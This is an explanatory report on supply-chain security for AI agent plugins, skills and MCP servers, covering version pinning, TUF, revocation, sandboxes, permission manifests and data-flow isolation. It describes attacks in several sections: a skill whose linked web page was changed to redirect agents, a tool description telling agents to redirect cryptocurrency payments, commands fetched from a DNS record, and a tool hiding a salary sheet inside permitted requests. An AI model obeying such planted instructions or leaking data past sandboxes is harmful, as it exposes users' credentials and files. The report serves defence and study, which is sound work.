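| Claude Code | 2.1.179 (16 June) | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
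| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | none reported | Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has announced no fix |
| Gemini CLI | none planned | Google is retiring the program and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

Antigravity is not affected because it has no plugin pinning system of this kind. Users who move to it avoid the flaw but lose the protection that pins were supposed to give.

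Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability. Software that looks for CVE numbers would therefore not warn a company about an old copy of Claude Code. Copilot users can reduce the risk by restricting who may add plugin sources and checking which repositories their pins refer to.

### A web page outside the package

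AIR's test skill shows how a plugin can turn harmful without any change to its files. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's file and its GitHub history in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. The file told the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new product. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which led to a site that AIR controlled.

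After several scanners passed the skill, AIR changed the page. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR had promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement, and that the new instructions were deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Hoppe's evidence from GitHub confirms what the skill contained, but not how many agents ran it.

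Every file in the skill had the same digest before and after the change. In the notation above, $F_t = F_0$ but $E_t \neq E_0$, so even a client that enforced every pin would have run the skill.

### Pinning by digest

A pin works only if the client enforces it each time:

1. The marketplace records the digest of the package that the reviewer examined.
2. The client downloads the package into a temporary folder that the agent doesn't use.
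3. The client computes the digest from the files it received and compares it with the record.
4. If they match, the client installs the package. If they differ, it deletes the download and tells the user.
5. The client repeats the check at every update, and ideally before each session, because another program on the computer could alter the installed files.

A Git commit can serve as the pin, but a separate SHA-256 digest of the package is safer. Most Git repositories still use SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same digest.

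The pin also has to cover whatever the plugin starts. Red Hat describes how a skill can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. If a pinned `mcp.json` launches a server by package name without a version, the client may still download the newest release. A publisher can avoid this by including the server in the package, or by recording an exact version and digest for each part.

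Pins also make updates easier to review, because a reviewer who has approved one version can examine only what changed in the next. According to Koi, postmark-mcp 1.0.16 differed from 1.0.15 only in the line that copied the email.

### The price of pinning

Pinning a plugin to its reviewed version blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. If a publisher fixes a flaw on Monday and the marketplace takes a week to approve the new version, users who follow the pin remain exposed for that week. The fix is already public during that time, so attackers can study it to find the flaw.

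Li, Guo and colleagues found that the agent's input rarely reaches the known flaws in a skill's software libraries, so delaying a library fix by a week probably does little harm in most cases. A fix for a flaw in the skill's own code is much more urgent.

Some organisations don't review every update and simply wait before installing it, in the hope that someone else will discover any problem first. The cases above give an idea of how long they would have to wait:

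| Malicious release | Available from | Discovery or removal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| paperclip-ai, on PyPI | 20 July 2026 | discovery the same day | under 1 hour |
| browser-use-headless, on PyPI | 13 July 2026 | discovery the same day | under 2 hours |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16, on npm | 17 September 2025 | public record on 26 September | 9 days |
| Paperclip skills, on skills.sh | 11 July 2026 | removal on 2 August | 22 days |

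The person behind the Paperclip skills also uploaded the two packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Waiting one day would have avoided both packages. It would have taken about nine days to avoid postmark-mcp and more than three weeks to avoid the skills, which is a long time to leave a serious flaw unrepaired. Waiting also doesn't help if everyone waits and nobody inspects the release in the meantime. Four cases are too few to set a general rule, but they suggest that waiting works better where outside researchers routinely inspect new releases.

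It is safer for a reviewer to examine urgent fixes ahead of the queue and move the pin by hand than for clients to immediately install any update a publisher marks as urgent. An attacker with a stolen publisher account would mark a malicious update as urgent too. Reviewing urgent fixes by hand requires staff who are available at short notice.

Organisations that hold back updates to the client itself face the same problem. A company that read the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 to decide whether to install it would have found no mention of Plugin4Shell.

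### Fresh approval after a change

A client can also store a record of what the user approved and ask again if anything in it changes. The record would include the plugin's permissions, the names and descriptions of its tools, the commands that start its servers, and the addresses it contacts. The client computes a digest of this information at the first approval and compares it with a new digest at each start. If the two differ, the client disables the changed part and shows the user the old and new text side by side.

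The security company Check Point found that an attacker could alter an MCP configuration in the code editor Cursor after the user had approved it (CVE-2025-54136). According to Canyon Road, another security vendor, the altered configuration could then run code every time the user opened the project. Cursor had linked the approval to the name of the entry rather than its contents, and it fixed the flaw by asking the user to approve the configuration again after every change.

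Too many approval requests weaken this protection, because users who see one for every spelling correction soon approve them without reading. A client can limit requests to changes that give a plugin more access or alter a tool's description, and leave the rest to a reviewer. But no method reliably separates minor edits to a skill from important ones, because one new sentence in SKILL.md can redirect the agent.

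Requiring fresh approval also misses changes that stay within a plugin's existing permissions. The postmark-mcp server already had permission to send email, and its malicious update changed one line of code. A client that compared only permissions and tool descriptions would not have asked the user to approve the update.

### Keeping instructions inside the package

Requiring a package to contain all the instructions its agent needs would defend against AIR's test skill. The publisher of a Stitch skill would copy the relevant documentation into the references folder, where a reviewer can read it and the digest covers it. Any later change would require a new release. But copied documentation goes out of date, particularly for a new product whose commands change every few weeks.

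Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a test by 0DIN, Mozilla's security research group. The researchers built a repository with ordinary setup instructions and no malicious code. During setup, a script fetched its commands from a DNS record (an entry in the internet's address system), which the attacker could edit. Neither a reviewer nor the agent could find the harmful commands by reading the repository. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will run, including anything it downloads.

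A marketplace can enforce part of this by rejecting packages that tell the agent to fetch and follow instructions or to download and run a program. It can't ban outside content, because a research skill has to read web pages and a support skill has to read customers' messages. The client can label such content as data, but a language model may still follow instructions in it. For a remote MCP server, nearly everything that matters is outside the package.

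### The Update Framework

Digests and signatures also don't show whether a release is current, because an old release remains correctly signed after its publisher has replaced it. If version 1.4 of the deployment assistant has a serious flaw that version 1.5 fixes, an attacker who controls a download mirror can keep offering version 1.4, and every signature check will pass.

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification designed to prevent this and to limit the damage from stolen keys. Sigstore uses it to distribute its root keys. TUF divides the authority to publish among four roles, each with its own keys. Every file a role signs has a version number and an expiry date.

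| Role | What it signs | What a thief can do with one of its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the list of valid keys for every role, and how many signatures each role requires | nothing, if root requires two or more signatures |
| Targets | the digest and size of each package | sign a false list, which clients reject unless the snapshot includes it |
| Snapshot | the current version number of every targets list | nothing without the timestamp key |
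| Timestamp | the current version of the snapshot, with an expiry date a day or so away | hide new releases for a time |

A client starts with a trusted copy of the root file. It downloads any newer root files in order, then the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list, checking each file's signature, version and expiry date. Finally, it downloads the package and compares its digest and size with those in the targets list. Plugin4Shell's four clients lacked this kind of comparison.

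Suppose an attacker breaks into the marketplace's server and steals the timestamp key, which has to be online because the server uses it every day. If the attacker also controls what clients download, they can sign new timestamps that still refer to yesterday's snapshot, so clients don't receive version 1.5. This works only until the old snapshot or targets list expires. The attacker can't add a malicious package, because they don't have the targets key. Once the marketplace discovers the theft, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that lists a replacement, and clients stop accepting the stolen key.

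A stolen targets key is more dangerous. Large marketplaces usually give each publisher a key that covers only their own plugins, so a thief can't use it to replace anyone else's. But the marketplace's server may add every properly signed upload to the snapshot automatically. A thief with the publisher's key and upload password could then release a malicious version, and TUF would deliver it. Requiring signatures from two people would prevent this, but many plugins have only one author.

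The protection against replayed versions comes from a simple rule. For the timestamp, let $v$ be the version on offer, $v_{\text{last}}$ the highest version the client has accepted, $t$ the current time and $t_{\text{exp}}$ the expiry date. The client accepts the file only if

$$v \geq v_{\text{last}} \quad \text{and} \quad t < t_{\text{exp}}$$

Suppose the client last accepted timestamp 212, which led to version 1.5 of the plugin. The attacker replays timestamp 180, from when version 1.4 was current. The client rejects it because 180 is less than 212. A new client has no earlier number to compare it with, but rejects timestamp 180 because the file has expired. If the attacker blocks all new timestamps instead, the client's copy expires within about a day, and the client can warn the user that it has lost contact with the marketplace.

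Running TUF takes considerable work. The marketplace has to sign a new timestamp at least daily, store the root keys offline with several people, and practise replacing them. If the daily signing fails, clients stop accepting updates, including security fixes. TUF also doesn't protect against a publisher who turns malicious, such as the publisher of postmark-mcp, who had full authority to release version 1.0.16.

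### Revocation

Revocation deals with releases that turn out to be malicious after people have installed them. Most marketplaces only delete the listing. Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to delete their copies by hand. The publisher of postmark-mcp removed the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies continued to forward email.

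Deleting a plugin often doesn't remove every copy, even online. Help Net Security describes AIR's test skill as withdrawn, but Hoppe found its main file still available in a public GitHub collection on 23 September, three months after AIR had revealed what the skill was.

Revocation works only if the client enforces it. The marketplace publishes a signed list of withdrawn digests, and each client regularly downloads the list and checks installed plugins against it. When the client finds a match, it stops any running server, prevents the agent from loading the skill, and tells the user why. The list has to override version pins, which would otherwise keep the user on the malicious version. It also needs its own version number and expiry date, or an attacker could keep sending clients an old copy.

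The marketplace can withdraw a single release or a publisher's key. Withdrawing a release blocks only that release, so an attacker can change one byte and publish the same plugin under a new digest. Withdrawing the key blocks everything the publisher signed with it, including honest releases, unless the marketplace sets a cut-off date as Windows does.

Clients also need a policy for when they can't reach the list. If they continue as normal, an attacker who blocks the connection can keep a malicious plugin running. If they disable every plugin, a short network failure stops all work that depends on plugins. A reasonable compromise is to accept the last valid list for a day or so, then start disabling plugins, beginning with those that have the most access.

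Even immediate revocation can't recover data a plugin has already sent. For the Paperclip skills, Zenity Labs advises users to treat the computer as compromised if the malicious program ran. If users can't rule out that it ran, Zenity Labs advises replacing every password and key the program could have read.

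## What a sandbox confines and what it costs

Revocation begins to help only after somebody has noticed the harm. A sandbox limits what a plugin can do from its first run, whether or not anyone suspects it. It is an enforced boundary on the files, network hosts, programs and memory that running code can reach, and usually also on the credentials it can use. (Researchers also run suspicious plugins in sandboxes to watch what they do, but here the purpose is to contain them.)

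A line in SKILL.md that forbids reading password files has no effect if the model ignores it. An approval prompt is stronger, but the user or client judges only the text of a command before it runs. With a sandbox, the operating system or another program outside the plugin's control checks each access as it happens. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the limits therefore hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

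For the deployment assistant's local server, suitable limits might look like this:

| Resource | Without a sandbox | With a suitable sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Files | reads and changes whatever the user can | reads the project folder |
| Network hosts | contacts any address | contacts the deployment service |
| Programs | starts anything installed on the computer | starts nothing else |
| Memory | on some systems, inspects the user's other programs | uses only its own |
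| Credentials | reads every saved key and token | uses one deployment token |

A sandbox's file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that code with free network access can send out any SSH key it can read, while code with free file access can escape the sandbox and gain network access. For example, it could add a line to a startup file that the user's shell later runs outside the sandbox.

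Credentials are hard to confine because plugins often need to use them. Claude Code has an optional feature that lets a command use a token without seeing it. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real token when a request goes to a host on the user's list. Any other host receives only the placeholder. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to make the swap, and Anthropic still labels the decryption setting experimental. A malicious command can still misuse the token at a listed host, for instance by deleting a deployment.

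### Kinds of sandbox

The lightest kind of sandbox applies operating-system rules to an ordinary process. On Linux, seccomp restricts which system calls (requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system) a process may make. It can block all new network connections, but it can't allow one file and block another, because it can't read the file names passed to a call. Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets a process give up access to chosen folders. Apple's Seatbelt restricts both files and network on a Mac. To escape, an attacker has to find a gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel, which the sandboxed process shares with everything else on the computer.

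Rules of this kind break some common tools. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux, and Anthropic lists tools that fail inside it. Docker doesn't work. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` can't connect even to permitted hosts, because they ignore the proxy. On a Mac, `gcloud` and `terraform` may fail to verify secure connections. A deployment plugin is likely to call these tools, and a user who exempts one from the sandbox restores that tool's full access.

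A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, but still uses the host's kernel. The plugin can see only the host folders mounted in the container. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) timed five MCP servers with and without Docker containers on a Mac and a Linux machine. Almost all the added delay came at start-up. On Linux, the simplest server took 395 milliseconds to start with a container and 76 without, a difference barely noticeable in a session where each call to the model takes far longer. The timings exclude downloading and installing the server, and the paper did not measure memory use, which matters to anyone running a dozen plugins.

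Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the plugin and the host. It handles most of the plugin's system calls itself. An attacker has to break gVisor and then attack the real kernel through the few calls that gVisor makes. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that the slowdown depended heavily on the task. A server that mostly waits for replies from a website would slow down little, but one that searches thousands of source files could become very slow. Google has since reworked gVisor's file handling, so the 2019 figure for opening files is probably too high now. Programs that need unusual system calls or special hardware may not run.

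Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, runs each workload in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker must break out of that kernel and then defeat the program and the processor features that isolate the virtual machine. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Firecracker requires a Linux host with hardware virtualisation, so it doesn't run directly on a Mac or on Windows. Its designers chose virtual disks over shared folders for security, which is inconvenient for a coding agent because the client has to copy the project in and the changes out.

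WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that have no system calls. A WebAssembly component can reach a file or a host only through functions that the surrounding program gives it, so it starts with no access. Microsoft's Wassette, released in August 2025, is an MCP server that loads agents' tools as WebAssembly components, each with its own list of permitted files, hosts and environment variables. To get past these limits, an attacker has to find a flaw in the WebAssembly runtime. The drawback is that publishers have to recompile their tools for WebAssembly, and components normally can't start other programs. The deployment assistant's `check_health.sh` is a shell script that calls other programs, so its publisher would have to rewrite it. *Not So Fast* (Jangda, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured WebAssembly's slowdown on standard processor tests in browsers.

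| Sandbox | Published cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | no separate system to start | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Container | 89 to 433 ms more at start-up, then under 1 ms per operation on average | Bühler and colleagues, 2025 |
| gVisor | system calls 2.2 times slower, large downloads 2.8 times, opening files 216 times | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| Firecracker | under 125 ms to start, under 5 MB of memory besides what the guest system uses | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
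| WebAssembly | 45% slower on average in Firefox, 55% in Chrome | Jangda and colleagues, 2019 |

The figures come from tests on different machines and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of relative overhead. The ranking by strength is also approximate, because a virtual machine and a WebAssembly runtime fail in different ways, and a strong boundary with broad permissions may protect less than a weak one with strict permissions.

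### One sandbox for the agent or one for each plugin

A client can put the whole agent in one sandbox or give each plugin its own. A single sandbox is much simpler, but it has to permit everything that any plugin needs.

Suppose a user adds a weather plugin to an agent that already has the deployment assistant. The deployment assistant needs the project folder, a deployment token and the host `deploy.example.com`, while the weather plugin needs only `weather.example.com`. If both run in one container, the weather plugin can read the deployment token and send it to `weather.example.com`, which the container permits. The container protects the rest of the user's computer but not the token, which is probably the most valuable thing inside it. The malicious weather skill on ClawHub stole the agent's secrets in much the same way.

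In the notation used earlier, let plugin $i$ need the actions $\mathcal{D}_i$. A shared sandbox gives every one of $n$ plugins

$$\mathcal{D}_1 \cup \mathcal{D}_2 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{D}_n$$

whereas separate sandboxes give plugin $i$ only $\mathcal{D}_i$. Each new plugin therefore increases the access of all the others in a shared sandbox.

Local MCP servers are easy to separate because each runs as its own process. Skills are harder to separate because their instructions all go into the same context, and the agent runs their scripts with the same shell tool it uses for everything else. To confine one skill, the client would have to identify which skill led the agent to run a given command, and the model may have combined several. Claude Code comes closest in its automatic mode, where the agent lists the extra hosts a command needs, a second model reviews the list, and approval covers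 only that command. This limits each command's network access but doesn't link the command to a plugin.

Even a plugin in its own sandbox can keep data from one task and reveal it in the next, because a client usually leaves a server running for the whole session. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, prevent this by starting a tool once without any user data, then making a fresh copy for each call that disappears when the call ends. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool each time. They mainly aim to stop data leaving through a permitted host, which neither AgentBound nor Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic tries to do.

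### Permission manifests

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. To apply it, someone has to know what the task requires. A permission manifest is a machine-readable list of the resources a plugin requests, which a client can show to the user and then enforce.

The skill format lets a publisher declare capabilities but doesn't require clients to enforce the declaration, and Agent Plugins 1.0 has no permission field at all. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that this undermines sandboxing too. A client may confine a skill, but nobody can tell whether the limits are right if the skill never had to declare what it needs. If the limits are too tight, the skill fails, and the user's easiest remedy is to remove the limits.

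ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier system that OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, did have binding manifests. Each plugin had to list its operations and their inputs, and the model could call nothing else. The code ran on the publisher's server, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before listing it. Li, Wu and colleagues call ChatGPT Plugins the only widely used extension system whose manifest limited a plugin to a declared set of actions. They say its adoption was low partly because publishers needed programming skill and partly because it could not describe procedures with many steps. Skills solved both problems by using plain language, which is much harder to turn into a list of permissions.

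### AgentBound

AgentBound is a research system that adds manifests and containers to existing MCP servers without changing their code. Bühler and colleagues based its list of permissions on Android's, removed those that only make sense on a phone, and added desktop ones such as running commands and reading environment variables. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the server's source code and documentation five times and drafts a manifest each time. A second model merges the drafts.
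2. The server's developer corrects the result and distributes it with the server.
3. When the server first starts, the client asks the user to narrow each general permission to a particular folder, host or variable.
4. The client starts the server in a Docker container that holds only those folders and variables. A firewall blocks every network address except those of the approved hosts.
5. If the agent later asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't include, AgentBound stops the server.

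For the deployment assistant, the second and third steps might produce:

| Manifest | What the user grants |
|---|---|
| `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` | the project folder, read-only |
| `mcp.ac.network.client` | `deploy.example.com` |
| `mcp.ac.system.env.read` | the variable `DEPLOY_TOKEN` |

Of the manifests generated for 296 popular servers, 83.1% allowed outgoing network access and 74.1% allowed reading files. At least 57% therefore allowed both, which is enough for a server to steal a file if the user doesn't restrict the folders and hosts. That makes the user's choices critical, and phone users have often accepted permission requests without thinking about them.

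The main accuracy figure, 80.9%, comes from a small sample. The team sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not reply. The reported percentages correspond to 17 developers who accepted the manifest, 4 who rejected it and 4 who were still discussing it. Leaving out those still discussing it, 17 acceptances out of 21 answers gives 80.9%.

In a second test, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 permissions, or about 96%. That figure overstates the generator's accuracy, because most servers don't need most permissions, and the versions count as agreeing when both leave one out, such as camera access. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generator had omitted a permission that the researchers included. Under AgentBound's rules,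 such an omission would usually make a server fail rather than give it too much access. Developers had reported no omissions, so they may not have checked closely.

The team tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that it stopped the attacks from eight servers and some of the attacks from a ninth, which combined several. One of the eight was a maps server that had secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's, and the firewall blocked the connection. The five failures included a clock server whose description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The clock server needed no forbidden access, because a different, legitimate tool would have made the payment.

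The manifests in the first collection came from the original, harmless versions of the servers. That is a fair test of a malicious update, such as postmark-mcp's, but not of a plugin that was malicious from the start. A model that writes a manifest from malicious code may list whatever permissions the code needs, and a malicious publisher can declare them directly. Someone still has to check whether the permissions fit the plugin's purpose, such as whether a weather plugin should be able to read files.

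AgentBound also has a weakness during installation. The container downloads and installs the server before the firewall rules take effect, because the package registry isn't normally on the list of approved hosts. npm packages can run their own scripts during installation, and these would have open network access and could presumably read the mounted folders too. Installing the package in a container without the user's files, and mounting them only after the firewall is active, would avoid this.

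### SkillFortify's confinement proof

AgentBound enforces limits while a server runs. SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's analysis tool, tries to prove before installation that a skill stays within the permissions it declares. A permission is a pair $(r, \ell)$, in which $r$ is one of eight resources, such as files, network or shell, and $\ell$ is a level of access:

$$\text{NONE} < \text{READ} < \text{WRITE} < \text{ADMIN}$$

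The analyser searches a skill for signs of access and assigns a level to each. A web address implies at least (network, READ), and a shell command implies (shell, WRITE). Let $C_{\text{inferred}}(r)$ be the highest level it finds for resource $r$ and $C_{\text{declared}}(r)$ the level in the manifest. The skill passes if

$$C_{\text{inferred}}(r) \leq C_{\text{declared}}(r) \quad \text{for every resource } r$$

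Similarly, when one skill calls another, the called skill may have no more access than its caller, so a chain of calls can never gain permissions. The drawback is that skills at the top of a chain accumulate permissions. For example, a research skill that calls another skill to save its report must have permission to write files, even though it never writes one itself.

Bhardwaj proves from these definitions that a skill that passes the check never exceeds its declared permissions. The proof depends on the analyser recognising every access, but its central step covers only behaviour that matches one of the tool's patterns. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the analyser may miss skills that construct addresses or commands as they run. The proof also treats a skill as a program with fixed behaviour, but the effect of a skill's written instructions depends on how the model responds to them.

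A second theorem concerns enforcement at run time. It assumes that a sandbox checks every action and that no skill can break out of it. Bhardwaj presents the theorem as a specification for future work, and SkillFortify doesn't include such a sandbox.

The permissions are also too coarse to support the paper's claim that a skill which passes can't steal data. The (filesystem, READ) permission covers both the project folder and the user's SSH keys. The (network, READ) permission allows ordinary web requests, which can carry stolen text in their URLs. A skill that declares both could pass the check and still send the keys to anyone. AgentBound's narrower grants handle this case better, although no proof supports them.

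SkillFortify flagged 250 of 270 malicious skills in Bhardwaj's own benchmark and none of 270 harmless ones. Twelve of the 20 misses relied on misleading names, which cannot be caught by examining a skill's contents. The test measures how well the tool detects known kinds of attack, and the confinement theorem did not affect the score.

### What clients isolate by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. A user who turns it on may assume that it covers plugins, but Anthropic's documentation limits it to shell commands:

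| Part of a session | Default | Sandbox on | Whole process in a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands, including a skill's scripts | user's full access | confined | confined |
| Local MCP servers | user's full access | user's full access | confined together |
| Hooks | user's full access | user's full access | confined together |
| Built-in file and web tools | permission rules | permission rules | confined, with permission rules |

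Turning on the sandbox would therefore not have restricted a malicious server like postmark-mcp. For the last column, Anthropic tells users to run the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its open-source sandbox runtime. That protects the rest of the computer but leaves plugins exposed to one another, as with the weather plugin. The sandbox runtime can also wrap a single MCP server, so a careful user can manually give each server its own sandbox.

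With the sandbox on, commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can still read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks those files. The sandbox permits no network hosts at first, and Claude Code normally asks before a command contacts a new one. Commands also can't change the files that define hooks, skills and MCP servers, since a command that added a hook could use it to run code outside the sandbox.

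Several of Claude Code's defaults favour convenience over confinement. If a required component is missing, it runs commands without a sandbox, as it always does on Windows outside the Linux subsystem. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. A company can switch off both fallbacks for all its employees, but Claude Code will then not start on Windows outside the Linux subsystem.

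Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Sandboxed commands run without approval, so people see fewer prompts and are more likely to read those that remain. The figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Anthropic claimed in the same announcement that sandboxing "fully isolated" even a successful prompt injection, but its current documentation says that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary".

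Codex has stricter defaults for commands. According to OpenAI's 2025 description, commands in a version-controlled project could write only inside the project folder and had no network access. The user had to approve any exceptions. Codex enforced these limits with Seatbelt on a Mac and with Landlock and seccomp on Linux.

Sandboxing was optional in OpenClaw, according to its documentation from early 2026. Users could run the agent's tools in Docker containers, but otherwise the tools ran directly on the computer. Code plugins ran inside OpenClaw's main process, which stayed outside the containers even with sandboxing on, and OpenClaw told users to treat these plugins as trusted code.

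NVIDIA's OpenShell, released in March 2026, always runs the agent in a sandbox. A policy file sets limits on files, processes, network connections and calls to AI models. An operator can change the network rules while the agent is working, but the file and process limits are fixed when the sandbox is created. Plugins in the same sandbox share its permissions, so separating them requires a sandbox for each.

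## What gets through a sandbox

A plugin can do serious harm inside a sandbox using only the access its job requires. Its code can hide stolen data in a request to a host the plugin needs to contact. Or the plugin may contain no malicious code, only instructions that lead the agent to misuse the access its user gave it. Rules strict enough to prevent either attack would also stop the plugin from doing its job.

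### A salary sheet in an invoice request

Aun and colleagues built a signed text-recognition tool that works as advertised but also steals data. When an office agent gives it a salary sheet, the tool keeps a copy in memory. The agent later gives it an invoice, which the tool has to send to `ocr.example`, the outside service that recognises the text. The tool adds the salary sheet to the same request. The signature is valid, the host is on the approved list, and the agent gets the correct text of the invoice.

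They tested the tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source sandbox that Meta released in May 2026. It loads small programs into the Linux kernel to control which files a server opens, which programs it starts and which hosts it contacts, and it can reapply these limits at every call. In the test session, an agent summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice for text recognition and posted a summary of a press release. The researchers planted random strings in the protected documents and counted a leak whenever one reached a host that wasn't allowed to see it. They ran each malicious version three times in each of MCPGuard-Dynamic's seven configurations:

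| Hidden behaviour | Three configurations without the kernel programs | Four configurations with them |
|---|---|---|
| sends data to a host that is not on the list | leaked every time | blocked every time |
| adds documents from earlier calls to a permitted request | leaked every time | leaked every time |
| adds files that it may read but does not need | leaked every time | leaked every time |

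MCPGuard-Dynamic worked as designed. It controls whether process $p$ may contact host $d$. A request containing only the invoice and one containing the invoice and the salary sheet have the same $p$ and $d$, so a rule that depends only on $p$ and $d$ must allow both requests or block both.

A filter that reads the requests can miss stolen data if the tool encodes it. The researchers' detector looked for the planted strings in several encodings, including hexadecimal and invisible characters, but it had a list of the exact strings, which a filter in an office would not have.

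Restarting the tool before each call would erase the stored salary sheet. But some calls legitimately need both documents, such as when the agent asks the tool to annotate the invoice using the salary sheet as a reference. A single process then holds both documents, even though the agent is allowed to read both and `ocr.example` is allowed to receive only the invoice.

### Germline execution

The fresh copies that Aun and colleagues make for each call are part of a defence they call germline execution. It ensures that the copy that can reach a host never receives anything the host isn't allowed to see, rather than trying to recognise theft. The name comes from biology, where changes to an animal's body cells don't pass into the germ cells that produce its offspring.

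Each document $x$ has a set of labels $\ell(x)$, such as *finance* or *hr*, and each host or other recipient $d$ has a clearance $c(d)$, the set of labels it may see. If a call involves the documents $X$, recipient $d$ may see

$$V(d) = \{x \in X : \ell(x) \subseteq c(d)\}$$

The invoice has the label *finance*, the salary sheet has the label *hr*, and `ocr.example` has clearance only for *finance*, so $V(\texttt{ocr.example})$ contains the invoice alone. A call then works like this:

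1. At installation, the agent platform checks the tool's signature and starts it as a parent process, which loads the code but never receives user data.
2. For each call, the system takes the hosts that the tool declares in its signed manifest, along with the recipients of its result, and groups them by what they may see. It reads the labels but not the documents. It also separates hosts with different clearances, because one host's reply could contain data that the other may not see.
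3. A broker, which is a trusted program outside the tool, checks that the parent is still clean. If it finds a second thread, an unexpected open channel or shared writable memory, it refuses to run the tool.
4. The broker makes one copy of the parent for each group, beginning with the group that may see the least. A copy receives the documents its group may see and only the names of the others.
5. The copies have no network access. They pass their requests to the broker, which delivers a request only if it comes from the copy responsible for that host.
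6. The broker destroys each copy when it finishes.

The annotation call needs two copies:

| Copy | Documents it holds | Requests to `ocr.example` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | invoice | the broker delivers them | the broker discards it |
| Second | invoice and salary sheet | the broker never delivers them | goes to the agent |

The second copy still needs the recognised text to do its work. If it makes the same request as the first copy, the broker returns the same reply. If hidden code has added the salary sheet to a request, the two requests differ, so the broker returns a placeholder and records the mismatch. Replaying the call later can show whether the tool's requests depended on data the host wasn't allowed to receive.

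A benign tool that needs to keep data, such as a session token, between calls stores it with the broker, which keeps separate storage for each clearance. A tool that keeps such data only in its own memory loses it after every call.

The system makes a copy of the tool for every declared host, including hosts the tool never contacts, because waiting to see which copies are needed could leak secrets. If the system made a host's copy only when the copy with all the documents tried to contact that host, hidden code could reveal a secret bit by contacting the host when the bit was 1 and not when it was 0. In a test of this shortcut, the host recovered all 64 bits of a secret.

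### How well it works

For the main test, Aun and colleagues wrote 52 malicious updates to five MCP servers and ran 51 attack cases three times each:

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and hosts | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a fresh process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
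| Germline execution with all documents in one copy | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

Limiting files and hosts more than halved the leaks, so sandboxing is still worthwhile even though it can't stop them all. In the fifth row, a clean start for every call still left nine leaks, which shows how much the separate copies matter.

The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, so these percentages don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. They also used a language model to generate 91 more malicious variants. Germline execution stopped all 91. A list of approved hosts stopped the 71 that sent data to an attacker's host, but none of the 20 that used a permitted host. Aun and colleagues say that the variants are not an independent benchmark and do not show how common either kind of attack is.

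They also prove that, under their assumptions, what a host receives cannot depend on documents outside its view, whatever the tool's code does. The proof is stronger evidence than the zero in the table, because their detector might have missed an unusual encoding.

A call that needs one copy takes 10 to 49 milliseconds, and each further copy adds about 56. A call with three copies took 97 milliseconds, hardly faster than restarting the tool, which took 103. Most calls should avoid this delay, since 31 of the 33 calls in the ordinary test session needed only one copy. Four official MCP servers ran without changes to their code, though their median call times rose from between 1 and 18 milliseconds to between 39 and 110. That increase is small for an agent that spends seconds waiting for its model.

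### What it assumes

Someone has to label the documents and decide what each host may see. If a company clears `ocr.example` for *hr* by mistake, the salary sheet goes through. Few people label the files on their own computers, so germline execution is more practical for a company that already classifies its documents.

The proof also assumes that a call's arguments are public. It covers the salary sheet if the agent passes it as a labelled document, but not if the agent copies a salary into an ordinary text argument.

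The proof doesn't cover timing either. Hidden code could signal a secret by choosing when to send a request. Running the copies one after another, rather than in parallel, reduced one such channel from about 38–48 bits per second to at most 0.61.

The broker can't copy a remote server, so it has to treat every reply as if it may contain anything the server was ever allowed to access, which also blocks legitimate work. In one test with an honest remote tool, the broker stopped all three attempts to post publicly, while ordinary labels stopped one.

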